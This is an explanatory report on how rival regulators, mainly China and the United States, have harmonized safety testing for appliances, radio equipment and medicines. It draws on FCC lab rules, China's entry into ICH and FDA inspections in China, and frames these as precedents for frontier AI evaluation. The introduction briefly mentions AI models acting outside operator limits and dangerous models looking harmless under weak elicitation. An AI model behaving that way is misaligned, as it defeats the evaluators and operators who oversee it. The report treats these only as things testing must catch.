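# Precedents for harmonizing safety testing between rival regulatory systems, and what they imply for frontier AI

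## What it means to harmonize safety testing between rivals

Governments require tests of medicines, aircraft, reactors and telecoms equipment before anyone can sell or operate them. Each government writes its own rules, so a company that works in several countries may have to prove the same thing several times. Technical harmonization means aligning different regulators' written requirements and test methods, whether or not the regulators accept each other's results. Convergence is a broader term for any narrowing of the differences between regulators, by agreement or otherwise.

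China and Western countries have tried to harmonize testing in several fields, with mixed results. Seven cases, in medicines, vaccines, nuclear power, aircraft, telecoms and equipment security, can help show under what conditions rival or very different states came to agree on how to test something, and whether those conditions hold for testing the most capable AI models.

Frontier AI evaluation tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for dangerous tendencies, such as acting outside the limits an operator has set. Evaluators also try to break the model's safeguards. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out the most a model can do, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The United States and Britain each have a government institute for this work,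 while Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has no single equivalent. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

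### Four levels of acceptance

"Agreement on testing" can mean at least four things. Suppose a German company makes an electric coffee pot with a wireless chip, so the owner can start it from a phone, and wants to sell it in China and the United States.

1. Shared terms and methods. Engineers in all three countries mean the same thing by "test" and "certificate", and they measure the temperature of the handle in the same way. They may still disagree about how hot a handle may get.
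2. Common written requirements. The countries adopt the same limit for the handle. Each still tests the pot itself.
3. Acceptance of foreign test data, subject to one's own review. The Chinese certifier reads the German laboratory's report instead of repeating every test, then makes up its own mind.
4. Acceptance of a foreign authority's decision. A German approval is enough, and the pot goes on sale with no further review.

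ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is a pure example of level 1. This international standard only defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment (showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements) and sets no limit for any product. The exchange of practices that Bessent described would reach level 1 at most.

Levels 2 and 3 already exist for the electrical parts of the coffee pot. IECEE, the certification system of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), runs the Certification Body (CB) scheme, which offers one test to international standards and one certificate for use in many countries. The common requirement is incomplete because the scheme allows national differences where a country has not fully adopted the IEC text. TÜV Rheinland's *CB Certificate* lists both China and the United States as participants. China takes part through the China Quality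 Certification Centre (CQC), and CQC's *IECEE-CB Certification* reports that 54 member countries recognise its certificates.

CQC's *Principles for Recognizing CB Test Certificates* shows how much review level 3 involves. A foreign certificate counts towards China's compulsory product mark only with the full test report attached. The applicant must also supply a sample of the product, which CQC may test again. The model, manufacturer and factory must match those in the Chinese application. CQC may challenge a certificate more than three years old, and it runs extra tests for any requirements of the Chinese standard that the foreign report does not cover. Even this routine arrangement for household appliances includes a political condition. CQC rejects any certificate or report marked "R.O.C.", for Republic of China, Taiwan's official name.

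Because the coffee pot has a wireless chip, it falls under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States. Level 4 exists here too. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) describes agreements with partner countries in two phases. In phase one, the FCC accepts the partner's test data. In phase two, it also accepts, within limits, the partner's equipment approvals. Of the 39 private certifiers that may approve equipment for the American market, 16 are in seven partner countries, including four in Germany, one of which could approve the coffee pot for sale in the United States.

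It would apply American rules when it did so. Germany and the United States therefore don't need the same requirements for radio equipment, and a pair of countries can reach level 4 without level 2. The levels measure how much of the judgment a state hands over, and countries don't have to go through them in order. A formal agreement is not always necessary either. The FCC has no such agreement with China, yet for about a decade it accepted test data from Chinese laboratories on its own initiative.

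### Mutual recognition and reliance

Level 4 usually relies on mutual recognition, an agreement under which each authority treats the other's certificates or inspections as valid in its own territory. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes agreements, which governments sign and which usually involve the regulator directly, from arrangements, which laboratories' accreditors or other bodies can make among themselves. Its glossary also distinguishes recognising a result, which means acknowledging that it is valid, from accepting it, which means using it. A regulator can therefore use a rival's data without publicly finding that the rival's system is sound.

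A state that agrees to mutual recognition can later withdraw it. According to the FCC, every agreement covering the 16 foreign certifiers lets the United States contest a certifier's competence and withdraw recognition. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade is even less demanding. It encourages members to accept each other's results whenever possible, but only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as its own.

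Under reliance, as WHO (2020) defines it for medicines regulators, an authority may give "significant weight" to foreign assessments but remains responsible for its own decision. This goes slightly beyond level 3, because the authority uses another's interpretation of the data as well as the data itself, but it stops short of level 4. IMDRF (2026), a forum of medical device regulators, uses the term more broadly and counts mutual recognition as one of several mechanisms of reliance. WHO's narrower definition is more useful for rivals because it makes clear who makes the decision. A government that would never tell its public that a rival's certificate is good enough can still say that its own experts reviewed the rival's evidence and approved the product.

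### Who does what, and where distrust enters

A standards body writes the requirement and often the test method. Omissions in the standard can cause distrust. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element. A standard can also cause distrust by favoring one country's industry. A rule that a water pipe must withstand a certain pressure lets makers choose the material, whereas a rule that the pipe must be copper of a given gauge excludes steel. A government that suspects a rival of steering the committee will look for rules like the copper one.

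A laboratory, either independent or owned by the manufacturer, runs the test and reports the data. A foreign reader of its report has to trust that the staff measured honestly and that the pot tested was the same as the pots sold, which is why CQC demands a specimen and a matching factory. The FCC also argues that laboratories see confidential details of new products early, which creates a risk of theft and foreign surveillance.

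An accreditor judges whether laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditors evaluate one another across borders, so in principle a regulator can trust a foreign laboratory because other accreditors have checked the one that approved it. A regulator can also use accreditors from its own country, as the FCC did when it let three American accreditors vouch for laboratories in China. But accreditors do not consider national security, as the FCC notes in a footnote.

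An inspector examines a design, product or installation and decides whether it meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps describe inspection as more subjective than testing, since it often depends on professional judgment, and the finding generally covers only the items or batch inspected. A foreign inspector also needs the host's permission to enter, and a host with long notice can fix or hide problems before the visit.

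The regulator sets the legal requirement, decides what may go on sale and punishes false reports, though it may let private certifiers issue individual certificates, as the FCC does. It has more trouble enforcing its rules abroad. The FCC can compel a laboratory in the United States to answer its questions, but it complains that companies in countries without a reciprocal agreement have used the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal papers abroad, to avoid answering for repeated violations. An authority that relies on a foreign regulator also has to worry about whether that regulator could rule against its own government's wishes.

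### Safety and security

Safety concerns whether a product will fail, while security concerns whether its maker, or another state, could misuse it. A coffee pot that overheats has a safety problem. If someone uses the pot's wireless chip to enter the owner's home network, that is a security problem, even if the pot works properly.

Rivals can cooperate more easily on safety testing than on security testing. If the product is an internet-connected cooking pot, neither side wants it to start fires in its own kitchens, and a second laboratory can repeat the safety measurements. Security testing is harder to share because the maker can send the pot new software after the laboratory has finished, and a laboratory that finds a weakness may have reasons to keep quiet about it.

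Until 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recognised testing laboratories based on their technical ability, without considering who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* (2025). In May 2025 it barred any laboratory in which an entity on one of several US security lists holds 10% or more of the equity or votes, or which such an entity otherwise controls. By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it. The FCC excluded them because of who controlled them, and did not need to show that any of their measurements were wrong.

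One of the laboratories, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology, asked the FCC to reconsider. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reports the academy's argument that a state-owned laboratory is not a danger to American security if it works to international standards. Meeting those standards would show competence, but the FCC had asked about allegiance, which better test results could not have proved.

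### Regulators that differ and states that are rivals

Although the United States and the European Union have different regulators and rules, they signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Regulators that differ in this way face costs, habits and legal obstacles, but they can reduce their doubts about each other by visiting and comparing results. Strategic rivals are states that see each other as possible opponents in a conflict and guard their technology accordingly. Evidence that a foreign laboratory is skilled may not reassure them, and a very capable laboratory can worry them more than a clumsy one.

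Trade grievances blur the distinction. On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to bar laboratories and certifiers in countries that deny reciprocal treatment to American ones, including China, starting in December 2028. The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* reports that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and warned that the laboratories could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. He had also appealed to fairness in an April 2026 FCC statement, arguing that until 2015 the agency had accepted tests only from the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements, and that it should restore reciprocity.

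Thubron reports in *The FCC wants to ban Chinese labs from certifying electronics* that China's Commerce Ministry called the plan discriminatory. CAICT, a Chinese state institute among the 23 excluded laboratories, said the proposal would also affect India, Thailand and the Philippines, the last two of which are American treaty allies. The October 2026 vote is therefore poor evidence of what rivalry does by itself, since the formal test was lack of reciprocity. The 2025 ownership rule is better evidence because it singled out laboratories for their ties to a government that Washington regards as an adversary.

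Commercial incentives consistently favored testing in China. Thubron cites reported prices of about $400 to $1,300 for basic FCC testing there, compared with $3,000 to $4,000 in the United States, and many of the Chinese laboratories are close to the factories. American trade groups opposed a ban on all Chinese laboratories.

### Five questions for each case

The same plain questions apply to a vaccine, a reactor and a mobile network.

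1. Who wanted agreement? Companies that pay for repeated tests, regulators with too few staff and governments in search of standing may all support the same arrangement, and may lose interest at different times.
2. What did the parties test? It could be a finished product, a factory, the competence of a regulator or the risk of misuse by another state.
3. Who could check? The doubtful side may be able to repeat the test, keep a sample or enter the plant, or it may have only a document to go on.
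4. What level did they reach? The level on paper can differ from the level in practice, as when an authority may accept foreign data but orders new tests anyway.
5. What happened when relations worsened? An arrangement can end outright, carry on among technical staff, or stay in force while one side stops using it.

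## China's entry into the drug harmonization council and its acceptance of foreign trial data

A company must show each country's regulator that a new medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it there. Until 2017, China often wanted companies to prove this again in Chinese patients, sometimes years after other countries had approved the medicine. It then joined the council that writes shared testing guidelines for Western and Japanese regulators, and began to approve some imported medicines based entirely on foreign trial data.

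### How the council works

Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan set up the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) in 1990, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The topics of ICH guidelines include how to test whether a drug spoils in storage, run a clinical trial and organize an application. ICH does not approve medicines.

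ICH remained small for its first 25 years, with Canada and Switzerland joining after the founders. In October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law (Swissmedic, *ICH Meeting in Geneva, Switzerland, 11–16 November 2017*). The announcement invited regulators from the rest of the world to join as members (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *ICH announces organisational changes as it marks 25 years of successful harmonisation*, 2015). An Assembly of all members now governs ICH, and a smaller Management Committee oversees its daily work. Slides from PAHO, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, show that the founders and the Canadian and Swiss regulators have permanent seats on the committee. Up to four other regulators and two industry groups can hold elected seats.

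A new guideline goes through five steps.

1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a draft.
2. The Assembly confirms that there is enough scientific agreement, and the regulators adopt the text as a draft guideline. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, calls these two parts 2a and 2b.
3. Each regulator consults the public in its own territory, and the experts revise the text.
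4. The regulators adopt the final version. Industry has no vote at this point, as EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a training page for patients, explains.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

Countries can diverge again at the fifth step. Regulators "are expected to implement" what they have adopted, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, but ICH has no court or inspectors to compel them. It relies on surveys that compare its members' performance.

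According to PAHO, a regulator can join the ICH only if it has attended at least three ICH meetings in the previous two years, sent experts to working groups and already applied certain basic guidelines. Zhou's *China Focusing Innovation Through ICH Global Regulatory Vision* lists three "Tier 1" guidelines that a member must apply from the start, covering stability testing (Q1), the manufacture of active ingredients (Q7) and the conduct of clinical trials (E6). A new member has five years to adopt the five Tier 2 guidelines. Three of these deal with reports of side effects, one with a shared dictionary of medical terms, and one with the Common Technical Document, a standard format for applications. The remaining guidelines form Tier 3.

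Membership therefore brings a regulator to level 2, common written requirements. It does not oblige anyone to accept another country's data or decisions.

### Why China joined

*Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* (Su, Liu et al., 2022) reports that 22,000 applications to test or sell drugs were waiting at China's drug regulator in September 2015. The regulator had too few trained reviewers. Companies often waited three to five years for permission to start a trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Innovation The Big Winner As China Joins ICH*. Half of the imported drugs that China approved between 2014 and 2016 had been approved elsewhere more than seven years earlier.

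*China's reform of the regulatory system for medical products and its impact* (Song, Sang and colleagues, 2019) dates the start of the overhaul to August 2015, when the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a reform. The regulator hired reviewers, prioritized important drugs, dropped some approval steps for studies of generic drugs and made companies check for fraud in the trial data behind 1,622 applications. It had cleared its backlog by the end of 2017.

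China joined the ICH during the second stage of the reform. Its regulator had used some ICH texts since 2010 and made membership a priority for 2017. The ICH Assembly voted to admit the regulator at a meeting in Montreal that ended in June, according to minutes reported by RAPS (2017). FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* reports that China aimed to bring in foreign medicines faster and make its domestic industry more competitive.

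Chinese companies did not all welcome these aims equally. The FDA (2017) published slides from an October 2017 workshop on generic drugs that summed up what membership meant for domestic firms as "Survival of the fittest". Stronger firms could hope to use one set of trials for several markets. Dan Zhang, whose Beijing company ran drug studies for others and so stood to gain, told Pink Sheet that membership felt like China joining the World Trade Organization a second time. The strong firms grew quickly. In 2021 China approved 38 new domestic drugs and 32 imported ones, whereas imports had made up about two thirds of approvals over the previous decade.

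Foreign companies wanted access to China's very large market. Theresa Mullin, a senior official at the American regulator, the FDA, visited her Chinese counterparts and welcomed their membership, according to BioPharm International's *China Joins ICH Global Harmonization Efforts*. Membership also carried prestige, because the World Health Organization (WHO) then used it to define a "stringent" regulator. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that WHO proposed to drop that link after ICH began to expand. By then, sharing the guidelines was no longer enough to show that a regulator applied them well.

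China soon gained a say in running the council when the Assembly elected it to the Management Committee in June 2018, together with Singapore and South Korea (ICH, 2018). At the same meeting, Taiwan's regulator became a member under the name "Chinese Taipei". Such names are sensitive enough that the Chinese certifier rejects test reports marked "R.O.C.", but the neutral label let both regulators take part in ICH.

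### The new rules on imported drugs and foreign data

Three older rules had delayed the approval of imported drugs. A foreign drug had to reach Phase II, the middle stage of human trials, before anyone could test it in China. Another country normally had to approve the drug before its maker could apply to sell it in China. From 2014 the maker also needed a separate approval for a registration trial, even if Chinese hospitals had already taken part in the drug's global trial. Su and colleagues write that many people saw this last step as pure bureaucracy.

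China removed all three obstacles in October 2017. The decision had strong political backing, since the offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the reform plan that month. Companies could now test a drug in China and the United States at the same time, and apply for approval in each country without waiting for the other's decision.

In July 2018 the regulator published principles on foreign trial data. According to CMS's *China issue the rule of accepting overseas clinical trial data of drugs*, a law firm's note, the data must be complete, accurate and traceable, and the trial must meet both Chinese and ICH standards of good practice. The company must show how the body handles the drug and whether the drug is safe and effective. The regulator can then accept the data in full, in part or not at all. It can be more lenient with partly accepted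 data if the drug treats a life-threatening or rare disease, or a disease in children, and patients in China have no effective alternative.

China then opened a special route for urgently needed foreign drugs in November 2018. It covered a list of medicines that the United States, the European Union or Japan had approved within the past ten years. Reviewers had six months to assess each drug, or three for a rare-disease drug, and relied mainly on foreign trials. By the end of 2021 they had approved 51 of the 81 drugs on the list.

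China's regulator still asks whether a drug might act differently in Chinese patients. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* (Zhu and Chen, 2024) describes the requirements from 2020. If the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the general population and the company has found no sign of an ethnic difference, the regulator may reduce or waive trials in China. If there is a sign of a difference, or nobody has looked for one, the company must run a "bridging study" in China, a smaller trial that tests whether foreign results apply to Chinese patients.

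These rules put China at level 3, since its own experts still review the foreign data and can order another study. Acceptance need not be mutual. In 2022, the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a Chinese cancer drug whose trial results came only from China.

### Two guidelines on ethnic differences

China's approach follows two ICH guidelines. One of them, E5, covers ethnic factors in the use of foreign data, both biological, such as genes and body weight, and environmental, such as diet and medical practice. For example, a gene variant that slows the breakdown of some drugs is more common in East Asia than in Europe, so the same dose may build up to a higher level in the blood. Under E5, drugmakers can use a bridging study to settle such doubts without repeating every trial.

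E17 is meant to prevent the repetition. It covers multi-regional clinical trials, in which hospitals in several regions follow one protocol so that several regulators can use the results. Planners consider possible ethnic differences before the trial starts, decide how many patients to recruit in each region, and later compare the regional results. ICH (2017) announced its decision on these trials in November 2017, and Su and colleagues date China's official adoption of E17 to November 2019.

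Comparing a drug's effects between regions is difficult. Suppose a company tests a blood-pressure drug on 1,000 patients in several countries and gives half of them a placebo. In every country, including China, the drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 2 mmHg more than the placebo, and individual results have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The full trial has about an 89% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit.

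Suppose also that the planners' consistency rule requires the effect measured in Chinese patients to be at least half the effect measured in the whole trial. If 100 patients are Chinese, 50 on each treatment, the standard error of the Chinese result is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 mmHg, which is as large as the effect itself. For all 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.63 mmHg.

The drug's chance of passing is the chance that the Chinese effect is at least half the overall effect.

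- The average answer is 2 − 1 = 1 mmHg.
- The variance is 4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 3.7. The 4 comes from the Chinese result and the 0.1 from half the overall result. The 0.4 corrects for the Chinese patients' presence in both.
- The standard deviation is √3.7, or about 1.92 mmHg.

The average is therefore only 0.52 standard deviations above zero, so the drug has a 70% chance of passing even though it works equally well in China. The middle column below shows the chance of passing for other numbers of Chinese patients. The last column shows how often a drug with no effect in Chinese patients would pass.

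| Chinese patients out of 1,000 | Chance of passing if the drug works equally well in China | Chance of passing if it does not work in China |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 37% |
| 100 | 70% | 32% |
| 200 | 78% | 27% |
| 300 | 84% | 25% |

To give a good drug an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 234 Chinese patients, nearly a quarter of the trial, so at most four countries could each demand that many. Real trials have usually enrolled far fewer. Zhu and Chen found that in the main trials behind 327 drugs the FDA approved from 2012 to 2019, the median share of Asian patients was 4.6%, or 46 in a trial of 1,000.

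Whether a small group passes or fails the check is thus weak evidence about whether an ethnic difference exists. The regulator has to consider other evidence, such as drug levels in the blood, and has a good deal of discretion. Two regulators could apply E17 in good faith to the same trial and disagree about whether to ask for more Chinese patients.

### Did new medicines reach China sooner?

China formally adopted the ICH guidelines quickly. Verma and Arora (2026), in *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, count 46 in effect by 2021. Zhou reports that by May 2021 China had fully applied all of the Tier 1 guidelines and three of the five in Tier 2. It planned to apply the last two on 1 July 2022, about a month after the five-year deadline. Zhang and Xiao, who work for the drug companies Merck Serono and Eli Lilly, state in *China's Evolving Role* that China has since adopted all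 71 guidelines. These counts do not show whether China follows the guidelines in each review.

ICH's own 2024 survey is better evidence because it covered companies as well as regulators (26 and 19 respectively, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH report of 2024 implementation survey*). Use of Tier 3 guidelines among the surveyed regulators rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024. RAPS's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* reports that ICH attributed the rise to better implementation and adherence in Brazil, China and Türkiye.

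Permission to start a trial also came much faster. Zhang and Xiao report that reviewing an innovative drug's trial application took 14 months in 2012 and a median of 30 working days in 2023. The results for final approval are more mixed. Su and colleagues compared 353 new drugs that China approved from 2011 to 2021 across three periods. The table gives the medians for each period.

| Year of approval in China | Review time, imported drugs | Review time, domestic drugs | Delay for imported drugs after first approval abroad |
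|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 19.9 months | 32.5 months | 5.1 years |
| 2014–2016 | 10.0 months | 34.1 months | 7.2 years |
| 2017–2021 | 14.5 months | 16.7 months | 5.0 years |

Domestic companies gained the most from shorter reviews. The delay for imported drugs, often called drug lag, only returned to its 2011–2013 level, and the drop from the middle period, whose figure is based on only 18 drugs, was not statistically significant. These numbers may understate progress, because a country that opens its market lets in old medicines that had been waiting for years, which raises the median delay. The special route for urgently needed drugs was meant to let in such medicines.

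Zhu and Chen avoided that problem by starting from the year the FDA approved each drug. By November 2023, China had approved 135 of their 327 drugs (41.3%), with a median delay of 3.5 years. They found more recent drugs tended to arrive faster.

*Drug lag and associated factors of orphan drugs approved by the U.S* (Mo, He and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Zhu and Chen's result. It covers 242 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023. China had approved 49.2% of them by early 2025, with a median delay of 1,004 days, and newer drugs were less likely to have been approved there. However, drugs from late 2023 had little more than a year to reach China. Zhu and Chen's statistical method accounts for this shorter waiting time, but the one Mo and colleagues used for this question does not, so Zhu and Chen's result is the more reliable guide to the trend.

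Neither study supports the most optimistic description, which comes from *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*. It credits the ICH guidelines with reducing China's delay behind the United States to "near synchronization". That isn't true of imported drugs in general, though it may be true of some drugs that companies developed in both countries at once. The median delays also leave out every drug that has not arrived in China at all.

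The best evidence that China uses foreign data comes from its published review reports, which Zhu and Chen found for 106 of the 135 drugs. China approved 58 of these drugs on the same trials that the FDA had used. For 27 of those 58, the trials had no site in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. China approved ten more on other trials held entirely abroad. For the remaining 38, companies had run new trials with sites in China.

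China had approved 28 of the 31 drugs with a mainland Chinese site in the FDA's main trials, compared with 76 of the 233 with no Chinese site of any kind. Some of this gap must reflect company plans, because a company that intends to sell in China is more likely to recruit patients there. Sites in Hong Kong or Taiwan showed no clear benefit, though data from those patients should have helped if genetic differences were the main obstacle. This suggests that commercial plans, or the regulator's preference for mainland data, mattered more than biology.

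### Membership or domestic reform?

*Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence for an effect of ICH. The study measured submission lag, the time between a drug's first approval anywhere and the company's application in a given country, which separates the company's delay from the regulator's. China's median lag fell by 622 days between the period before its involvement with ICH and 2022, the largest drop among the ten markets studied.

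Dangy-Caye and colleagues work for the drug company Sanofi and for the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science in London, and their data came from 14 multinational drug companies. Such companies benefit from common rules, but they are also the ones who know when and why they applied for approval. The study's design is a bigger problem than these interests. It compares each country before and after it became involved with ICH, so the results also reflect everything else that changed at the time. The researchers caution that a regulator that joins ICH may also be improving its national procedures. South Korea is also a member, yet its submission lag rose by 63%.

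The order of events in China suggests that domestic reform, which did not require ICH's involvement, was the main cause of faster reviews. The regulator cleared its backlog by the end of 2017, while the first five ICH guidelines after China's entry took effect only on 1 February 2018, according to GaBI Online's *China adopts ICH guidelines and collaborates with UK*. Approvals of new drugs had already risen from nine in 2016 to 41 in 2017. Su and colleagues link part of the later gain for domestic drugs to holding factory inspections during the scientific review instead of after it, as China has done since July 2020.

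Membership probably did more for the acceptance of foreign trials. Since 2018 companies have been able to apply in China using the same format as in the United States and Europe. E5 and E17 also gave Chinese reviewers a method, already familiar to foreign companies, for deciding when foreign results were good enough. China might have managed this from outside ICH, as Singapore did when it set up formal reliance on other regulators before joining in 2017. But membership brought a deadline, regular surveys and training. Zhou counts 69 Chinese experts who took part in 1,026 ICH working-group calls between August 2018 and May 2021.

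Most likely, China's leaders had already decided to speed up drug approvals and open the market, and they used ICH's ready-made rules to do so. A country that has not made that decision should not expect the same results from joining.

### The position in 2026

China has kept its role in ICH while its relations with the United States have worsened. Verma and Arora report that China won re-election to the Management Committee in 2021 and 2024. ICH had grown to 25 members and 41 observers by November 2025, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025). In September 2025, China made permanent a route that lets companies start certain trials after a review of 30 working days.

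The largest remaining differences are in newer kinds of treatment. Verma and Arora compared the rules for cell and gene therapies in eight jurisdictions as they stood in June 2026. They place China and Brazil ahead of Russia, India and Mexico because both are ICH members and base their manufacturing guidance on international models. China's rules still have gaps, as do those of the United States, the European Union and Japan. None of the eight has a standard way to validate tests of how strongly a batch of living cells will act. The eight also differ on what a company must prove after it changes its manufacturing process, and on how much evidence to require when a disease is so rare that a trial can include only a few patients.

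## US inspection and acceptance of Chinese drug evidence

China now shares the ICH guidelines, but the FDA still sends its own inspectors to Chinese factories and hospitals and can still reject a Chinese trial. Part of the FDA's caution stems from a contaminated blood thinner that reached American patients a decade before China joined the ICH.

### Contaminated heparin

Doctors use heparin to prevent blood clots, including during dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and by 2007 much of the American supply originated in China. That winter, some American patients had severe reactions within minutes of a dose, including a sharp drop in blood pressure and difficulty breathing. By April 2008 the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not show that heparin had caused every one.

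Someone in the supply chain had mixed the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap imitation that chemists can make from animal cartilage. The standard test measured how well a sample slowed clotting. The imitation slows clotting too, so the adulterated batches passed.

The FDA published two better tests in March 2008. Capillary electrophoresis uses an electric field to pull molecules through a thin tube, where heparin and the contaminant imitating it travel at different speeds. Nuclear magnetic resonance places the sample in a strong magnetic field and measures signals that depend on the structure of its molecules. Chinese officials disputed that the contaminant had caused the reactions, but laboratories in any country could run the new tests and agree on whether a batch contained it.

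Neither the FDA nor China's drug regulator had ever inspected the Chinese plant that supplied Baxter, the main American seller. FDA staff had confused it with another plant that had a similar name, and the Chinese regulator had not inspected it because it was registered as a chemical company. The FDA opened offices in China later that year. *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes the Beijing office as some comfort to companies that may need an inspection in China.

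### What inspectors can detect

FDA inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules for making each batch to the same standard. They tour the production lines, question staff and compare the laboratory's original data with its reported results. They can find dirty equipment, missing records or a failed test that staff repeated until it passed. They are less likely to find an adulterant that a supplier added before the ingredient arrived, so heparin also needed a better chemical test.

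Inspectors at a hospital that took part in a clinical trial compare patients' files with the data the company sent to the FDA. They can check that the patients existed, gave consent and met the entry conditions, and that doctors reported side effects. But even perfect files cannot show that the trial compared the new drug with the right treatment.

Inspectors also visit only a sample of trial sites. In a Chinese trial of the lung-cancer drug sintilimab, they visited two of the 48 sites, according to the transcript of the FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting* (2022). If ten of 48 sites had falsified their records and inspectors chose two sites at random, they would have a 62% chance (38/48 × 37/47) of missing all ten. They would have to visit nine sites for a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The FDA can improve its chances of finding fraud by choosing sites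 with many patients or odd results, but it learns little about the sites it skips.

The FDA has usually announced its foreign visits in advance, despite the risk that a plant will hide its problems. In *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), an official explains that the right records and staff have to be available and that inspectors need time to arrange travel, access and visas. The host government can also cause delays. In an earlier dispute, described in Pink Sheet's *FDA Inspection Growth In China Stymied By Visa Issues*, the FDA had money for ten new drug inspectors and seven food inspectors in China, but Beijing had not issued their visas.

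Inspectors who do not read Chinese need an interpreter, and sometimes the plant supplies one. The FDA also has too few inspectors. RAPS reports that a witness told Congress persistent vacancies were reducing the number of inspections the agency could do.

Chinese law may also make it harder for the FDA to obtain records. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. Separate rules on human genetic resources restrict foreign access to patients' samples and genetic data. Neither bans FDA inspections, but a hospital may hesitate to give inspectors copies of its files before asking the authorities.

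### Inspection numbers and surprise visits

Sweeney reports about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, covering more than 90 countries. Far fewer inspections concern drug quality alone, and FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts these at just over 1,300 worldwide in fiscal year 2019. Foreign visits nearly stopped in 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel, and the worldwide total of drug quality inspections in fiscal year 2024 was still well below the 2019 level. Meanwhile, the FDA had more plants to oversee. Its catalogue lists 4,619 drug factories, and RAPS names China among five countries where the number of sites grew by more than 15%.

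Worldwide totals don't show how often inspectors went to China. Better figures may follow, because in May 2025 the president ordered the FDA to publish annual figures on its foreign inspections by country.

The same month, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot program in India and China. It argued that advance notice made inspections easier for foreign companies than for American ones. Its main evidence, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice. This comparison may exaggerate the difference between typical foreign and American factories, since the FDA now concentrates on plants it considers risky. According to RAPS, Sweeney said this focus had kept the agency from making routine visits every two years.

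The FDA has followed through at least in part. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the agency made more surprise drug inspections in China and India than in the previous year. The increase doesn't show whether these inspections find more problems, and Claud and Dormer (2025) warned in *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* that the results might take years to compile and understand.

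The FDA can also ask a factory to send its records. In November 2026, RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reported that two Chinese makers of active ingredients had refused such requests. Records are also a weak substitute for a visit. Representative Morgan Griffith pointed out at a congressional hearing that remote checks could miss unsanitary conditions, according to *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections*.

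### Whose inspections count

Mutual recognition agreements let the FDA use inspection reports from the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to meet its legal duty to inspect a plant. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) adds that remote assessments do not meet that duty. The United States has therefore reached level 4 with its European partners for factory inspections, but it has no such agreement with China.

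In November 2023, China became a formal applicant to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Its members, who include the FDA, train inspectors together and assess one another against common standards. Membership would give other regulators an outside assessment of Chinese inspectors, but it would not oblige them to accept those inspectors' reports.

China inspects foreign factories too. In March 2020 it suspended imports of Abraxane, an American cancer drug, after its inspectors found problems at a contract plant in the United States. Each country therefore insists on inspecting the other's factories and can block imports based on its own findings.

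### The self-inspection order of July 2015

China's regulator also had doubts about Chinese trials, and in July 2015 it ordered a check of 1,622 pending applications. A company could withdraw its application without penalty before the inspectors came, but if it didn't and they found fraud, it risked a ban on new applications. Companies withdrew most of the applications, around 80% by the usual estimate.

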